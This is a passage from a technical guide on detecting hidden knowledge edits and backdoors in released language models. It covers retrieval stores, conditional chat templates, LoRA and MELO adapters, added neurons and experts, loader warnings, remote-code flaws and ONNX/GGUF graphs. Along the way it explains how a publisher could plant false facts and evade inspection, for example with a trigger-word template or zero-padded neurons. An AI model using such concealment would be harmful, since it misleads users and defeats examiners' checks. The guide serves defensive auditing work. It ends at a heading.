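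An EREN release therefore needs a text file, a retriever and some prompts. EREN uses the public retriever Contriever without further training, so the code may just download it by name. The prompt for question answering begins "Read this and answer the question." and tells the model to reply "unanswerable" if necessary. Other wordings of that reply worked about equally well in preliminary tests, so a search for the exact word can miss a modified copy.

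With EREN, a T5 model without instruction tuning (training to follow written requests) reached only about half the edit quality of its instruction-tuned counterpart, so a notebook next to a plain base model is less likely to work. Chen and colleagues also ran EREN on GPT-3.5 through its API, and a release built that way needn't contain a base model.

EREN can combine notes to answer a question, which SERAC can't. If one note records a company's move to Leeds and another records a new mayor of Leeds, the answer to "Who is the mayor of the company's home city?" changes, although neither note links the company to the mayor. An examiner who reads the notes one at a time could miss the changed answer.

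### Facts in prompts and chat templates

In-context editing puts the new fact in the prompt and doesn't need a retriever or a separate store. In a release, the text could be in the chat template, a default system message (standing instructions before the user's first message) or the settings of the program that runs the model. A GGUF file can include the chat template in its header.

Some fixed text in a chat template is normal. The Llama 3.1 template, for example, inserts a knowledge cut-off and a date. The examiner should compare the release's template with the one from the base model's publisher, then run both on the same short conversations and compare the resulting prompts. The conversations should include some with and some without a system message, and some with several turns.

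The examiner should also read the template's source, because Hugging Face templates are small programs, written in Jinja, that can test what a message contains. A template could add "The Prime Minister is Keir Starmer" only if the user's message includes the words "prime minister". That one file would contain the store, the test and the replacement that a weight-preserving editor needs, and a test conversation without those words would not reveal it.

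The wording can show that the text is an edit. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) uses a prompt that lists "Edit Facts" and tells the model to follow them strictly. That prompt generates example reasoning, so finding the same phrase in a training file doesn't show that the release uses it to answer questions.

A fact in the prompt doesn't always change the answer. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing for LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Continuous Prompt Learning*, by a different Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), tested Llama 2 7B with retrieved facts placed as plain text before the question. With 100 edits, reliability was 27.42 per cent, against 27.30 per cent with no editor. EREN's results with instruction-tuned models were far better, so the examiner has to test the text with the model in question.

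The same paper describes LTE, an editor that fine-tunes the base model to follow facts in its prompt and then retrieves those facts from a text store. Comparing an LTE release with its base model would show changed weights, but the individual edits would still be in the text store.

### RECIPE's learned prompts

RECIPE stores edits as vectors instead of text. An encoder based on the language model RoBERTa turns each fact into a key $r_i$, and a small network turns the key into three artificial word vectors. If the fact matches a user's question, RECIPE places these vectors before the question's word vectors. The base model's weights don't change. With 10,000 edits to Llama 2 7B, reliability on the zsRE questions was still 93.79 per cent.

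To decide whether a fact matches, RECIPE encodes the question as a vector $q$ and finds the key with the largest product $q^\top r_i$. It applies that edit only if

$$q^\top r_i > q^\top r_\Theta$$

where $r_\Theta$ comes from a trained input called the Knowledge Sentinel. The threshold therefore differs from question to question.

For Llama 2 7B, each edit adds 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 numbers, or 24.6 kB at two bytes each. A store of $n$ edits should contain an array with $n$ rows of 12,288 numbers, and a second array for the keys. RECIPE doesn't need the original sentences after encoding them, so a publisher can delete them.

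An examiner who has the encoder can still search the store without running the base model. The examiner encodes a list of candidate questions, compares each with the keys, and keeps those that are closer to a key than to the sentinel. This should also find reworded questions, because RECIPE trains the encoder to match them. The examiner can then confirm a guess by encoding the question and answer as a full statement, which should reproduce the stored key almost exactly. Placing the three vectors before a suitable question in the base model should reveal the new answer.

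The stored vectors may hint at the edited facts without any guessing. Chen and colleagues plotted learned prompts for 100 facts, and the three-vector prompts lay closer to the word vectors of the facts' subjects and objects than the one-vector or five-vector prompts did. Listing the vocabulary entries nearest to each stored vector may therefore be useful, though a two-dimensional plot is weak evidence that this would identify a fact.

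The network calculates the three vectors from the key, so an examiner can recompute them and compare them with the stored prompt. If they differ, somebody has probably changed the prompt or the network since that edit.

### Stores of questions, triples and mixed parts

Several recent editors are designed for questions that require a chain of facts, and their stores can be easier to read than SERAC's. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (2025) describes an editor that stores each edited fact with the simple question it answers. An examiner who finds such a file can use those questions to test the model.

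In *EchoEdit*, Shi, Huang and colleagues represent facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object. One of their examples changes the capital of the United States from Washington, D.C. to Harrisville. EchoEdit collects neighbouring facts from an external knowledge graph, adds related facts from the language model, and uses written rules to update or remove the facts that the edit affects. A saved graph could therefore contain many true facts for each false one. Comparing the triples with a public source such as Wikidata should separate the false facts from the true ones, except where facts have changed since the source was last updated. EchoEdit also has a planner, a model trained on a larger model's output to split complicated questions into simple ones.

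*TASK Memory* (2026) combines text notes with a weight patch and steering vectors, which push the model's activations in a chosen direction. Text notes alone gave 69.0 per cent accuracy on multi-step questions, and adding the patch raised this to 76.8 per cent, so a publisher has a practical reason to combine the two. An examiner who finds either a text store or changed weights should still check for the other.

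### Searching a release

The search starts with the files that the base release doesn't have.

1. Identify each file by its first bytes, because anybody can change an extension. SQLite databases start with "SQLite format 3". Indexes from FAISS, a common vector-search library, start with a four-letter code such as "IxF2".
2. Open every text, table and database file and print the metadata of the weight files. Look for short statements, question-and-answer pairs and triples.
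3. Look for a second model. A second configuration or tokenizer is the clearest sign, and so are tensor names that begin with "distilbert" or "roberta".
4. Look for arrays that could hold embeddings. DistilBERT and Contriever produce 768 numbers per text. If the number of rows equals the number of lines in a text file, the two probably belong together.
5. Search the code, settings and README for other repositories, web addresses and database connections, and obtain what they refer to.
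6. Put the question behind each stored entry to the base model alone, and record where its answer disagrees with the entry.

A vector index often contains only vectors and row numbers. If the original text is missing, the examiner can encode candidate sentences with the same encoder and look for stored vectors at a distance near zero. This works best with an index that keeps full vectors, since compressed indexes store approximations.

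### Editor or document retrieval

Many legitimate products also search a text store before they answer, such as a company's support assistant that looks up the returns policy. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and EREN uses the same technique. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) classifies editors that look up an external knowledge base as retrieval, not genuine parameter editing. The boundary is unclear even in this paper, which cites GRACE both under retrieval and among the editors with auxiliary memory.

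The contents of the store are the best guide to whether it holds edits or ordinary documents. An editor's entries are usually short, and most contradict the base model's answers, because there is little reason to store an edit that changes nothing. Document collections mostly contain longer passages that add detail to those answers or agree with them. The sixth step of the search measures how many entries contradict the base model. If 90 per cent do, the store is probably a list of edits, although a collection of recent news could also score highly.

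The program's design is weaker evidence, although a second model that answers in place of the base model strongly suggests SERAC or a similar editor. Editors and ordinary retrieval products both commonly use a relevance threshold and instructions to prefer the stored text over the model's own knowledge. Retrieval products often show users their sources, which an editor doesn't need to do.

A store with one false sentence among 10,000 genuine help pages would look like ordinary retrieval, and the share of contradictions would barely change. The examiner should therefore judge entries individually, starting with those that contradict the base model and that the publisher's documentation doesn't explain.

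## Adapters, added neurons and added experts

SERAC and EREN keep their edits outside the network. Other editors add new parameters to the network and train only those. The new parameters can form a low-rank adapter, a few extra neurons in a feed-forward block, or extra feed-forward blocks (experts) with a router that chooses between them. An examiner can usually tell which kind they have found from the shapes of the added tensors. It is harder to tell whether the tensors contain an edit, because people also use adapters and experts for ordinary fine-tuning.

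### Low-rank adapters

LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, adds the product of two narrow matrices to an existing weight matrix. If the original matrix $W_0$ has $m$ rows and $d$ columns, the output for an input $x$ becomes

$$h = W_0 x + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A x$$

where $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The rank $r$ is small. At rank 8, an adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 attention matrix has 8 × 4,096 numbers in each of its two matrices, or 65,536 in total. The original matrix has 16,777,216.

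Hugging Face's PEFT library, the usual software for adapters, saves an adapter as two files. "adapter_config.json" lists the base model, the rank, $\alpha$ and the target matrices, and "adapter_model.safetensors" contains two tensors for each target, whose names end in "lora_A.weight" and "lora_B.weight". A rank-8 adapter for one value matrix of Llama 2 7B has an 8 × 11,008 tensor and a 4,096 × 8 tensor. An examiner can tell the rank from these shapes but not $\alpha$, and so without the configuration knows the direction of the change but not its strength. The configuration's "modules_to_save" entry lists modules that PEFT saves in full, so the file for a low-rank adapter can also contain a complete replacement for a base matrix.

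If a publisher merges an adapter into the model by adding $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ to $W_0$, the base weights change and the edit appears in an ordinary weight comparison.

Training normally starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so a new adapter has no effect. If $B$ is all zeros in the release, the adapter is untrained. After training, $B$ contains only what training put there, while $A$ still has traces of its random start. Since $B$ determines what the adapter adds to the output and $A$ determines which inputs it responds to, the edit's new answer should be easier to recover than the question. A singular value decomposition of $BA$ gives at most $r$ output directions. As with WISE's difference matrix, these may show which tokens the adapter makes more likely, especially if the adapted layer is late in the network.

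The examiner can also rank candidate prompts by the length of $BAx$, as with a WISE side memory. The ranking is less reliable here, because ordinary LoRA training doesn't explicitly optimize for a large length on edited prompts and a small one on others.

Plain LoRA is a poor editor because it lacks this test. *MEMoE* (Wang and Li, 2024) compared it with other editors, using rank 8 and 50 training steps. After 30 simultaneous edits to Llama 2 7B, reliability was 25.32 per cent and locality 52.01 per cent, so nearly half of the unrelated answers had changed. After 1,000 edits in successive batches of ten, both figures were below 1 per cent. A publisher who wants to plant one fact could probably do better with more careful training, but an adapter with many edits needs some way to stay inactive on unrelated inputs.

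### MELO's blocks and its store

*MELO* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combines LoRA with a store that resembles GRACE's codebook. It divides the adapter into blocks, and each batch of edits trains only its own block. With a partial rank of 2, the first batch trains the first two columns of $B$ and the first two rows of $A$, the second batch trains the next two of each, and so on. A thousand edits in batches of 100 need ten blocks, which gives the adapter a total rank of 20.

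For each edit, the store contains a key, taken from the model's activations at an earlier layer, and the number of the block that holds the edit. MELO groups nearby keys into clusters, each with a centre, a radius and a label for the answer. For a new prompt, it finds the nearest cluster centre. If the prompt's activation lies within that cluster's radius, MELO switches on the block for the nearest key in the cluster. Otherwise, the base model runs without any block.

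A complete MELO store gives an examiner more information than a GRACE codebook. When GRACE expands an entry to cover another edit, it doesn't save the second key, but MELO adds the new key to the cluster, so the number of keys is close to the number of edits. The block numbers show the order in which the publisher trained the batches. The examiner can test candidate prompts against the keys, as with GRACE. After a match, the examiner can switch on only the relevant block and read the answer without interference from the others.

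The store can also be incomplete. If a new edit conflicts with an existing cluster, MELO shrinks the cluster and removes any edits that now fall outside it, but it doesn't retrain the block that held them. A block can therefore contain answers that no prompt triggers any more, and running the model with each block switched on in turn might recover some of them. This also works if the store is missing, and takes ten runs per prompt for ten blocks.

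MELO's keys are likely to take more space than its adapter. Yu and colleagues count 0.12 million extra parameters for 1,000 edits to T5-Small, but they include only the LoRA blocks. Even if each key has only 512 numbers, a thousand keys add 512,000 more. A large array of activations beside a very small adapter is therefore a reason to suspect MELO. A list of radii in which one value keeps recurring is another, because a new cluster starts at a fixed radius unless it conflicts with an existing one. The default radius was 75 for T5-Small, 10 for T5-Large and 1 for BERT and GPT-2 XL.

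Yu and colleagues built MELO on PEFT, but the standard library applies the whole adapter to every input without looking anything up in a store. A working MELO release therefore needs a modified PEFT, or other code that extends it, which the publisher has to include or persuade users to install. The examiner should compare any copy of PEFT in the release with the official release that has the same version number. PEFT's ordinary saving function writes only the adapter's tensors, so a publisher who relies on it will lose the keys. A user who loads such an adapter with unmodified PEFT will either get an error or have all ten blocks applied at once to every prompt.

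### One neuron for each mistake

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-Patcher*, add neurons to the last feed-forward block. Each neuron, or patch, has a key $k_p$, a bias $b_p$ and a value $v_p$. For an input $q$ to the block, the output becomes

$$\mathrm{FFN}_p(q) = \mathrm{FFN}(q) + a_p v_p, \qquad a_p = \sigma(q \cdot k_p + b_p)$$

The neuron should respond strongly to the mistake it corrects and hardly at all to anything else. Training therefore combines three objectives: producing the right answer, raising $a_p$ for the edited input, and keeping $a_p$ low for up to 40,000 saved activations from other examples. With GELU, training pushes $q \cdot k_p + b_p$ for unrelated inputs toward −3 or below, where the neuron's output is close to zero.

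For models that write text, Huang and colleagues add one neuron for each token the model gets wrong when given the correct beginning of the answer. If the model gets "Keir" wrong but continues with "Starmer" once it is given "Keir", the edit may require a neuron only for the first name, or the first part of it.

The number of added neurons is a rough guide to the number of edits. In the largest question-answering test, the original model made 2,766 mistakes, but 2,308 edits were enough because some also corrected later mistakes. The edits enlarged the model, the 139-million-parameter BART-base, by 4.5 per cent. Each added neuron has 1,537 parameters, so the growth corresponds to about 4,070 neurons, or 1.8 per edit.

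### From 11,008 neurons to 11,009

Huang and colleagues tested models with two feed-forward matrices per layer. Llama models have three, so an equivalent neuron would add a row to two of them and a column to the third. In the last layer of Llama 2 7B, two matrices would grow from 11,008 to 11,009 rows, and the value matrix would grow from 4,096 × 11,008 to 4,096 × 11,009. This would add 12,288 numbers, or 24.6 kB at two bytes each. The method's bias would also need extra tensors, because Llama 2's feed-forward blocks have no biases.

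The configuration sets the width of all 32 feed-forward blocks with a single entry, "intermediate_size". If this is still 11,008, the standard loader builds the last layer at that width, and three of the saved tensors don't fit. PyTorch stops with a size-mismatch error, even with strict name checking turned off. Transformers also stops by default. Its "ignore_mismatched_sizes" option lets loading continue but fills the mismatched matrices with new random values, which would ruin the last layer. Changing the entry to 11,009 makes the other 31 layers the wrong width.

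A publisher can get around this by adding a neuron made of zeros to each of the other 31 layers. Every layer then matches a configured size of 11,009 neurons, the zero neurons have no effect, and the standard loader runs the edit without special code. The change adds 393,216 numbers to the release. Publishers sometimes pad matrices to suit their hardware, but normally to a multiple of 64 or 128, and 11,009 is odd. Trained numbers in an added row would also rule out padding, because padding shouldn't contain any.

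To confirm that the original weights are unchanged, the examiner has to remove the addition before hashing. An extra row comes at the end of a safetensors matrix, so the first 90,177,536 bytes should match the base tensor. An extra column adds one number to the end of every row, so the examiner has to remove that number from all 4,096 rows before hashing. If the publisher inserted the neuron somewhere else, comparing hashes of individual rows or columns will find it.

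### Reading the neurons

A patch in the last layer is probably the easiest of these additions to interpret. No later layer transforms its value, so rescaling $v_p$ by the final normalization vector and multiplying it by the output matrix shows fairly directly which tokens it favours. Huang and colleagues initialize each key in the direction of the activation it should respond to, so the examiner can use the key to test guesses. This involves running candidate prompts through the base model, calculating $a_p$ for each, and looking for a few strong responses among thousands of weak ones. The prompts needn't match the original wording exactly, since the patched models answered about 82 per cent of reworded inputs correctly.

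The best evidence that such values are readable comes from a related editor, CaliNET. In *Calibrating Factual Knowledge in Pretrained Language Models*, Dong, Dai and colleagues (2022) took 100 of its value vectors, multiplied each by the output matrix and listed the 30 most probable tokens. They recognised a common theme, such as people, places or dates, for nearly 80 per cent of the vectors. In one example, the base model's leading guesses for the profession of Alice Hollister, a film actress, included lawyer, writer and nurse. With CaliNET, the most probable tokens were "film" and its variants. The themes are still much less specific than a list of edited facts.

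CaliNET trains a small feed-forward block and adds its output to the original block's. Dong and colleagues used 64 neurons for 100 facts and 256 for 1,000, so each neuron must help with several facts, and an examiner can't count edits by counting neurons. For the 1,000 facts, exact-match accuracy in T5-base rose from 0.94 per cent to 71.18 per cent. Training used several wordings of each fact, so an examiner who asks about an edited fact in different words still has a good chance of seeing the edited answer.

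CaliNET's block is separate, so the original matrices can keep their shapes, and the examiner would find two extra tensors. In a version for Llama 2 7B, each might be 256 × 4,096. In a model with two feed-forward matrices, a publisher could join the new block to the original one without changing the model's output. Adding 256 neurons to a width of 11,008 gives 11,264, a multiple of 256 that looks much more like hardware padding than the 11,009 produced by adding one neuron.

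### Added experts and their routers

MEMoE adds larger parts. Wang and Li place four experts beside one feed-forward block, the one in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, and keep the original block active:

$$h = W_0 x + \lambda \sum_{e=1}^{4} G_e W_e x$$

$W_0$ is the original block and $W_e$ is an expert. The router calculates the weights $G_e$ and sets all but the largest to zero, so only one expert contributes to each token. If each expert is as large as a Llama feed-forward block, the four experts add 541 million parameters, or 8 per cent of the model, and take up 1.08 GB, which is large enough to notice in a file listing.

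The router combines the token's activation with the average embedding of the named entities in the prompt, such as "United States". In Llama 2 7B, each of these vectors has 4,096 numbers, so the router matrix should be 4 × 8,192. MEMoE also has to find the named entities whenever the model runs, and Wang and Li do this with NLTK, a Python library for language processing. Language model code rarely imports NLTK, so an import deserves attention.

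Wang and Li (2024) changed the design in *LEMoE* because later edits were damaging earlier ones. LEMoE adds a new expert with its own key vector $k_i$ for each batch of edits and freezes the older experts. The router averages the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, passes the result through two small matrices to get a vector $v$, and picks the expert with the largest $k_i \cdot v$. The examiner should find one key vector per expert, and can calculate the routing for many prompts without running the model's layers.

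The number of experts shows how many batches of edits there were, but not how many edits. Wang and Li used five experts for both 100 and 1,000 edits by changing the batch size from 20 to 200.

(The paper gives the smaller batch size as 25, but its total of 100 implies 20.) They also grouped similar edits into the same batch, so if one expert contains a false fact about British politics, its other edits may well concern related subjects.

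Both routers always choose an expert, so their choice doesn't show whether a prompt concerns an edit, unlike a WISE routing score above the threshold. The size of the expert's output relative to the original block's may be a better clue. The examiner should also try a suspicious prompt with every expert, because MEMoE sent a reworded question to the same expert as the original only about 78 per cent of the time.

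Later designs combine experts with low-rank adapters. *ELDER* (2024) mixes several LoRA modules and trains the model to allocate them similarly for prompts with the same meaning. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026) also keeps the base weights frozen and selects LoRA modules by meaning. For models that handle images and text, *Tackling Multimodal Learning Challenges with Mixture-of-Expert* (2026) describes LiveEdit and Multi-MELO, which store individual updates as low-rank experts and retrieve them when needed. It also describes TIME, which uses more compact experts. An examiner should expect a release edited in these ways to contain many small pairs of matrices and a component that selects among them.

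### Edit or ordinary fine-tuning

The table gives the sizes these additions would have in Llama 2 7B, at two bytes per number. The MELO row assumes ten blocks of rank 2 and excludes the store.

| Addition | Layers affected | Numbers added | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 1 | 12,288 | 24.6 kB |
| LoRA, rank 8, one value matrix | 1 | 120,832 | 242 kB |
| MELO, two value matrices | 2 | 604,160 | 1.2 MB |
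| CaliNET, 256 neurons | 1 | 2,097,152 | 4.2 MB |
| LoRA, rank 8, all 224 layer matrices | 32 | 19,988,480 | 40.0 MB |
| MEMoE, four full-size experts and router | 1 | 541,097,984 | 1.08 GB |

The number of layers modified is more informative than the size of the addition. Ordinary fine-tuning often adapts matrices in every layer, while MELO's default settings target two to four matrices and the other editors in the table change one layer. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model has experts in most of its layers, so a single layer with experts and an intact original block is suspicious. This is only a clue, because PEFT lets anyone restrict an adapter to chosen layers, and a publisher can train a false fact into an adapter that covers the whole model.

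A trigger store, which holds saved examples to compare with a prompt's activations, is much stronger evidence of knowledge editing than added parameters alone, because ordinary fine-tuning doesn't need one. Its absence is only weak evidence against editing, since plain LoRA, added neurons and CaliNET work without one.

### Classifiers that inspect adapter weights

Several research groups have built classifiers to detect malicious adapters, mainly those with backdoors, where a hidden trigger in the prompt makes the model behave as an attacker wants. *PEFTGuard* (2024) reports 100 per cent accuracy on Llama 2 7B LoRA adapters trained on two poisoned instruction datasets. On a news-classification dataset, its accuracy ranged from 98.33 to 100 per cent, depending on the type of attack.

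Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, use a much simpler design. They calculate five statistics from the singular values of the update $BA$ for each of the four kinds of attention matrix, which gives 20 numbers per adapter. A logistic regression trained on benign and poisoned adapters then classifies new ones. It made no errors on the test adapters for Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B. However, these statistics don't cover an adapter that targets only feed-forward matrices, as MELO's does.

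*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) examines rank-16 adapters for the feed-forward matrices as well as the attention matrices of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 196 matrices in all. The features include the overall size of each update (adjusted for the matrix's dimensions), how evenly its singular values are spread, and the size of $B$ relative to $A$. Simple measures of size alone separated the backdoored adapters from the clean ones perfectly. That result comes from a single collection of adapters, and the size of an update also depends on the learning rate and training length, so the same cut-off may fail on adapters from other publishers.

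All these accuracy figures are for detecting backdoors, not factual edits. A backdoor usually has to work across many different prompts, while a false answer about the prime minister may need a smaller change. A clean result from one of these classifiers is therefore weak evidence that an adapter contains no edited facts. Before using one, an examiner should train some adapters with a single false fact and some harmless adapters, on the same base model and with the same target matrices, and check whether the classifier can tell them apart.

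## Checking whether the release uses the added parts

A stored edit does nothing until a program reads it, so the examiner has to find the code that could read the added memory or adapter and check whether following the publisher's instructions runs that code.

### What the standard loader does with extra tensors

Most people load a release with from_pretrained, a function in the Transformers library. Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains that the function's automatic version chooses a model class from the configuration file. The function then fills a model of that class with the tensors in the weight files. If a folder contains both safetensors files and pickles, the function reads the safetensors files, so an edit that exists only in the pickles doesn't affect people who load the release this way.

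Version 5 of the library, first released in January 2026, introduced dynamic weight loading, which Hugging Face's *Transformers v5 release notes* list among the significant changes. According to Hugging Face's *Dynamic weight loading*, every model now goes through this system, which can rename, split, join or transpose tensors as it loads them. The tensor names in a Llama file already match those in the model, but in other architectures a tensor with an unfamiliar name may still be an ordinary part of the model. For Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, the loader stacks the separate expert matrices into one tensor, and its search pattern accepts any expert number. An added ninth expert would therefore go into the stack instead of appearing as a stray tensor, and the stack would probably have the wrong shape for a model with eight experts.

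After loading, the library prints a report if the file and the model disagree.

| Tensor | What Transformers 5 does | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| In the file, but the model has no place for it | ignores it | a warning, "UNEXPECTED" |
| In the model, but not in the file | fills it with new starting values | a warning, "MISSING" |
| In both, with different shapes | stops, unless the user allows mismatches | "MISMATCH", then an error |
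| In the file, with a name on the class's ignore list | ignores it | nothing |

The first three rows follow the source code of the report, published by Hugging Face (2025). A note below the report reads that unexpected tensors are "not ok if you expect identical arch". An examiner comparing a release with its base expects an identical architecture, so the warning matters. Most users probably dismiss it because it usually has a harmless cause. In the forum thread *AutoModel with ClinicalBERT gives UNEXPECTED warning*, a user of version 5.3.0 asked about eight unexpected tensors. They belonged to two components that BERT needs only for its original training tasks, and the reply correctly said that the user could ignore them.

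The report is not a complete list. It merges tensors whose names differ only in the layer number, and if there are more than ten layers, it prints only the first and last. For Llama 2 7B, it therefore looks the same whether unexpected tensors are in all 32 layers or in only 11 that include the first and last. Setting `output_loading_info=True` returns each name separately but still omits those on the ignore list. *PreTrainedModel 类代码分析*, a walk through the version 4 code, shows that this list belongs to the model class, so a publisher who supplies a class can choose which names to hide. A script can also turn off the library's warnings. It's safer to list the names in the safetensors headers and compare them with the state dict of the loaded model.

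A saved GRACE edit shows why the examiner should read the whole loading report. If the file contains all 294 names, the standard Llama class loads the original value matrix and reports the other three tensors as unexpected, which leaves the plain base model. But if the saving software kept only the wrapper's name for the matrix and dropped its usual one, the standard class should report the matrix as missing and fill it with new values. The release would then give damaged answers unrelated to the edit.

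### Model code and generation code

The library runs the Python classes listed under "auto_map" only if the user sets trust_remote_code=True, so the examiner should look for that setting in the README and in every example script. "auto_map" can also point to code in a different repository. Hugging Face advises users to load custom models from a fixed commit, because a publisher can replace the code later without changing the weights.

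In the Python file, the class declares its tensors in its constructor and does the calculation in its "forward" function. The examiner should trace each added tensor from the constructor to "forward". Searching for the full tensor name isn't enough, because a program can build a name from parts or load every tensor in a file.

Custom generation code is easier to overlook because the release's model class and weights can be standard. A model's "generate" function repeatedly calls the model to produce text, and a repository can replace this function with its own. Hugging Face provides an example repository with a copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and a generation function that prints a custom message. The examiner should call the model directly as well as through "generate". If the direct call gives the same next-token scores as the base model but the generated text differs, the generation code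 or its settings are the likely cause.

This code also normally needs `trust_remote_code=True`, with some exceptions in older versions. Hugging Face's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`* describes a 2026 fix for one exception. Before the fix, a call that named a local folder ran that folder's generation code without the setting. This particularly affects examiners, who usually work on a local copy.

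A Python file in the Transformers library's cache doesn't prove that its code ran. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, warns that some versions of the library save a custom generation file to disk before asking for the user's consent. One copy of the CERT/CC advisory lists versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 as affected and another lists 4.57.0 to 5.16.1, so it's best to treat all versions from 4.49.0 to 5.16.1 as affected.

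Turning trust_remote_code off hasn't always blocked outside code. VPN Central's *Hugging Face Transformers RCE Flaw Can Run Code Through Malicious Model Configs* describes a flaw that Pluto Security disclosed in June 2026. The config.json entry that selects the attention software could name a repository on the Hub, and Transformers would fetch and import code from it. The flaw affected releases from version 4.56.0 until the fix in version 5.3.0. An examiner should look for repository names anywhere in the configuration and record which version of Transformers the publisher tells people to install.

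### Adapters and pickles

An adapter can become active without any custom code. Hugging Face documents that from_pretrained looks for "adapter_config.json", loads the base model named in that file, and then applies the adapter. This requires the PEFT library. Without it, a test can't show the adapter's effect, so finding no edit is not evidence that the release has none. The named base model also needs checking, because it may not be the one whose weights are in the folder.

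Transformers warns about unexpected tensors in a LoRA adapter, and Hugging Face's *[PEFT] Add warning for missing key in LoRA adapter* added a warning for missing ones. If every tensor in an adapter is unexpected, the adapter has no effect when Transformers loads it, usually because it was made for a model with different layer names.

A pickled model loads only if the user has the classes it names, so a pickled GRACE edit needs EasyEdit or other code that defines GRACEAdapter. With that code in place, the edit can work immediately. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loading function has rejected pickles of whole models by default. The publisher's instructions should therefore contain "weights_only=False" or name an older version of PyTorch, and either is a useful clue that the release is a pickled whole model.

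Old pickles sometimes contain the code as well. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.serialization* shows that the default format before version 1.6 stores the source text of each model class where it can, along with the source file's path. PyTorch uses this text to check whether the class has changed and doesn't run it, but an examiner can read it to see how the publisher's version of the class used each tensor. Files in the newer format are ZIP archives and begin with "PK".

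### Modified libraries and servers

A requirements file that points to a Git repository instead of an ordinary package is a warning sign, because the repository may hold a modified version of Transformers or PEFT. The repository's code should be nearly identical to the official version, and if it is, comparing the two file by file takes a few minutes.

Server software has its own settings that control whether added code can run. Since version 2.0, Hugging Face's server program Text Generation Inference has required the --trust-remote-code flag to convert pickles or run community inference code. The command that starts the server is therefore part of the evidence, as is the container image if the publisher supplies one.

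The program that runs the model can also alter its output. According to Hugging Face's documentation, "generate" can take a function that changes the next-token probabilities. A server script could use such a function to favour one name over another with a few lines of code. The script could also run SERAC, which doesn't have to be inside the model. An examiner who has the model folder but not the server script can't rule out either.

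### Exported graphs

ONNX files store the model's operations along with its weights, so an examiner can usually tell from the file alone whether the model uses the added parts. The examiner starts at the output and works backwards through the operations. If no path connects an added tensor to the output, the tensor has no effect on it. The search has to include the smaller graphs inside conditional operations, and the examiner needs the library that defines any operation outside the ONNX standard.

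The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) recommends comparing the exported graph with a reference copy of the intended architecture and looking for extra gating layers, direct connections from input to output, and custom operations that don't appear in the source code. The comparison is quick, but it often misses logic spread across many ordinary-looking operations. The survey also explains that clean Python code isn't enough to clear an ONNX file, because the export software can add a branch that isn't in the source. The security firm Protect AI has reported such models on public hubs.

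Software can trace these paths automatically. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) presents a checker that labels data and follows the labels through every operation in an ONNX graph. It is meant to prove that one user's input can't affect another user's output when a server processes both together. The researchers tried it on 1,680 model files from 519 repositories. The same technique should work for an added tensor if the label goes on the tensor instead of a user's input.

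Exporting can also remove an edit. Some exporters run the model once on a sample input and record only the operations that ran. If WISE's code used the main memory for that sample, the exported ONNX model may not contain the side memory and would then always give the base model's answers. If a release offers several formats, the examiner has to check each one.

### What happens in a conversion to GGUF

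GGUF files contain tensors and metadata but no operations. llama.cpp is the program that most often runs these files, and according to its instructions for adding a new model, a developer must define the architecture and write its calculations in llama.cpp itself.

The standard converter has a table of supported tensor names. It drops a few leftover buffers, such as attention masks and "inv_freq" tables, and stops with an error on any other name missing from the table. It also stops if the index file and the weight files list different tensors. In *Thanks, How ?*, the Hub user bharatcoder got that error with two embedding matrices of a T5 model.

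Someone could modify the converter to let an extra tensor through, but an official build of llama.cpp would normally refuse the resulting file because it checks that the file contains as many tensors as its code for the architecture requested. A GGUF file with a working side memory therefore needs a modified llama.cpp. If the file loads in an official build, the examiner can focus on edits that don't need extra tensors, such as a sentence in the chat template or an adapter merged into the weights before conversion.

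### Active, inert or undecided

The following procedure works for any of these routes:

1. Write down the publisher's instructions exactly, including commands, settings, package versions and anything else the user has to install. If there are none, use the standard loader.
2. Collect all the code that these instructions run, including code from other repositories.
3. Read that code and mark every place that could use the addition.
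4. Run the release as instructed on an isolated computer, and log which files the program opens and which operations use the added tensors.
5. Replace or remove the addition in a copy of the release, run the same prompts, and compare the outputs.

The addition is active if it changes any output in step 5. It is inert if the examiner has all the code and neither the code nor the logs show any use of the addition. In all other cases the answer is "cannot be told from these files". That covers releases with missing code, such as a private server program, and releases whose code uses the addition but for which the examiner hasn't yet found a prompt where the addition changes the output.

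One changed output is enough to prove that an addition is active. Unchanged outputs are much weaker evidence that it is inactive, because a good editor leaves unrelated answers alone and the examiner may not have asked a question that the edit affects. An editor usually has to run its test on every input, so the log in step 4 should show the program reading GRACE's keys or WISE's side memory even for a single unrelated question. A short script can produce this log, because PyTorch lets a script intercept every tensor operation.

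A log of opened files can also show whether the release uses an added text store or database. It can't show whether the release uses a single added tensor in a weight file, because the loader opens that file anyway.

A release can load a tensor into memory without using it. The spare copy of the original layer in EasyEdit's GRACE adapter, for example, is unused, even though the adapter's class has a place for it and the loading report doesn't list it.

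Programmers often check whether a tensor affects a model's output by filling it with NaN ("not a number"), a value that normally spreads through every later calculation. This test fails for WISE and GRACE. If WISE's side memory contains only NaNs, its routing score is also NaN. The comparison "score greater than threshold" is then false, so the model uses its main memory and the answer looks normal. Filling GRACE's keys with NaN causes the same problem. In both cases, the examiner would wrongly conclude that the tensor has no effect.

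### A release with one unexplained matrix

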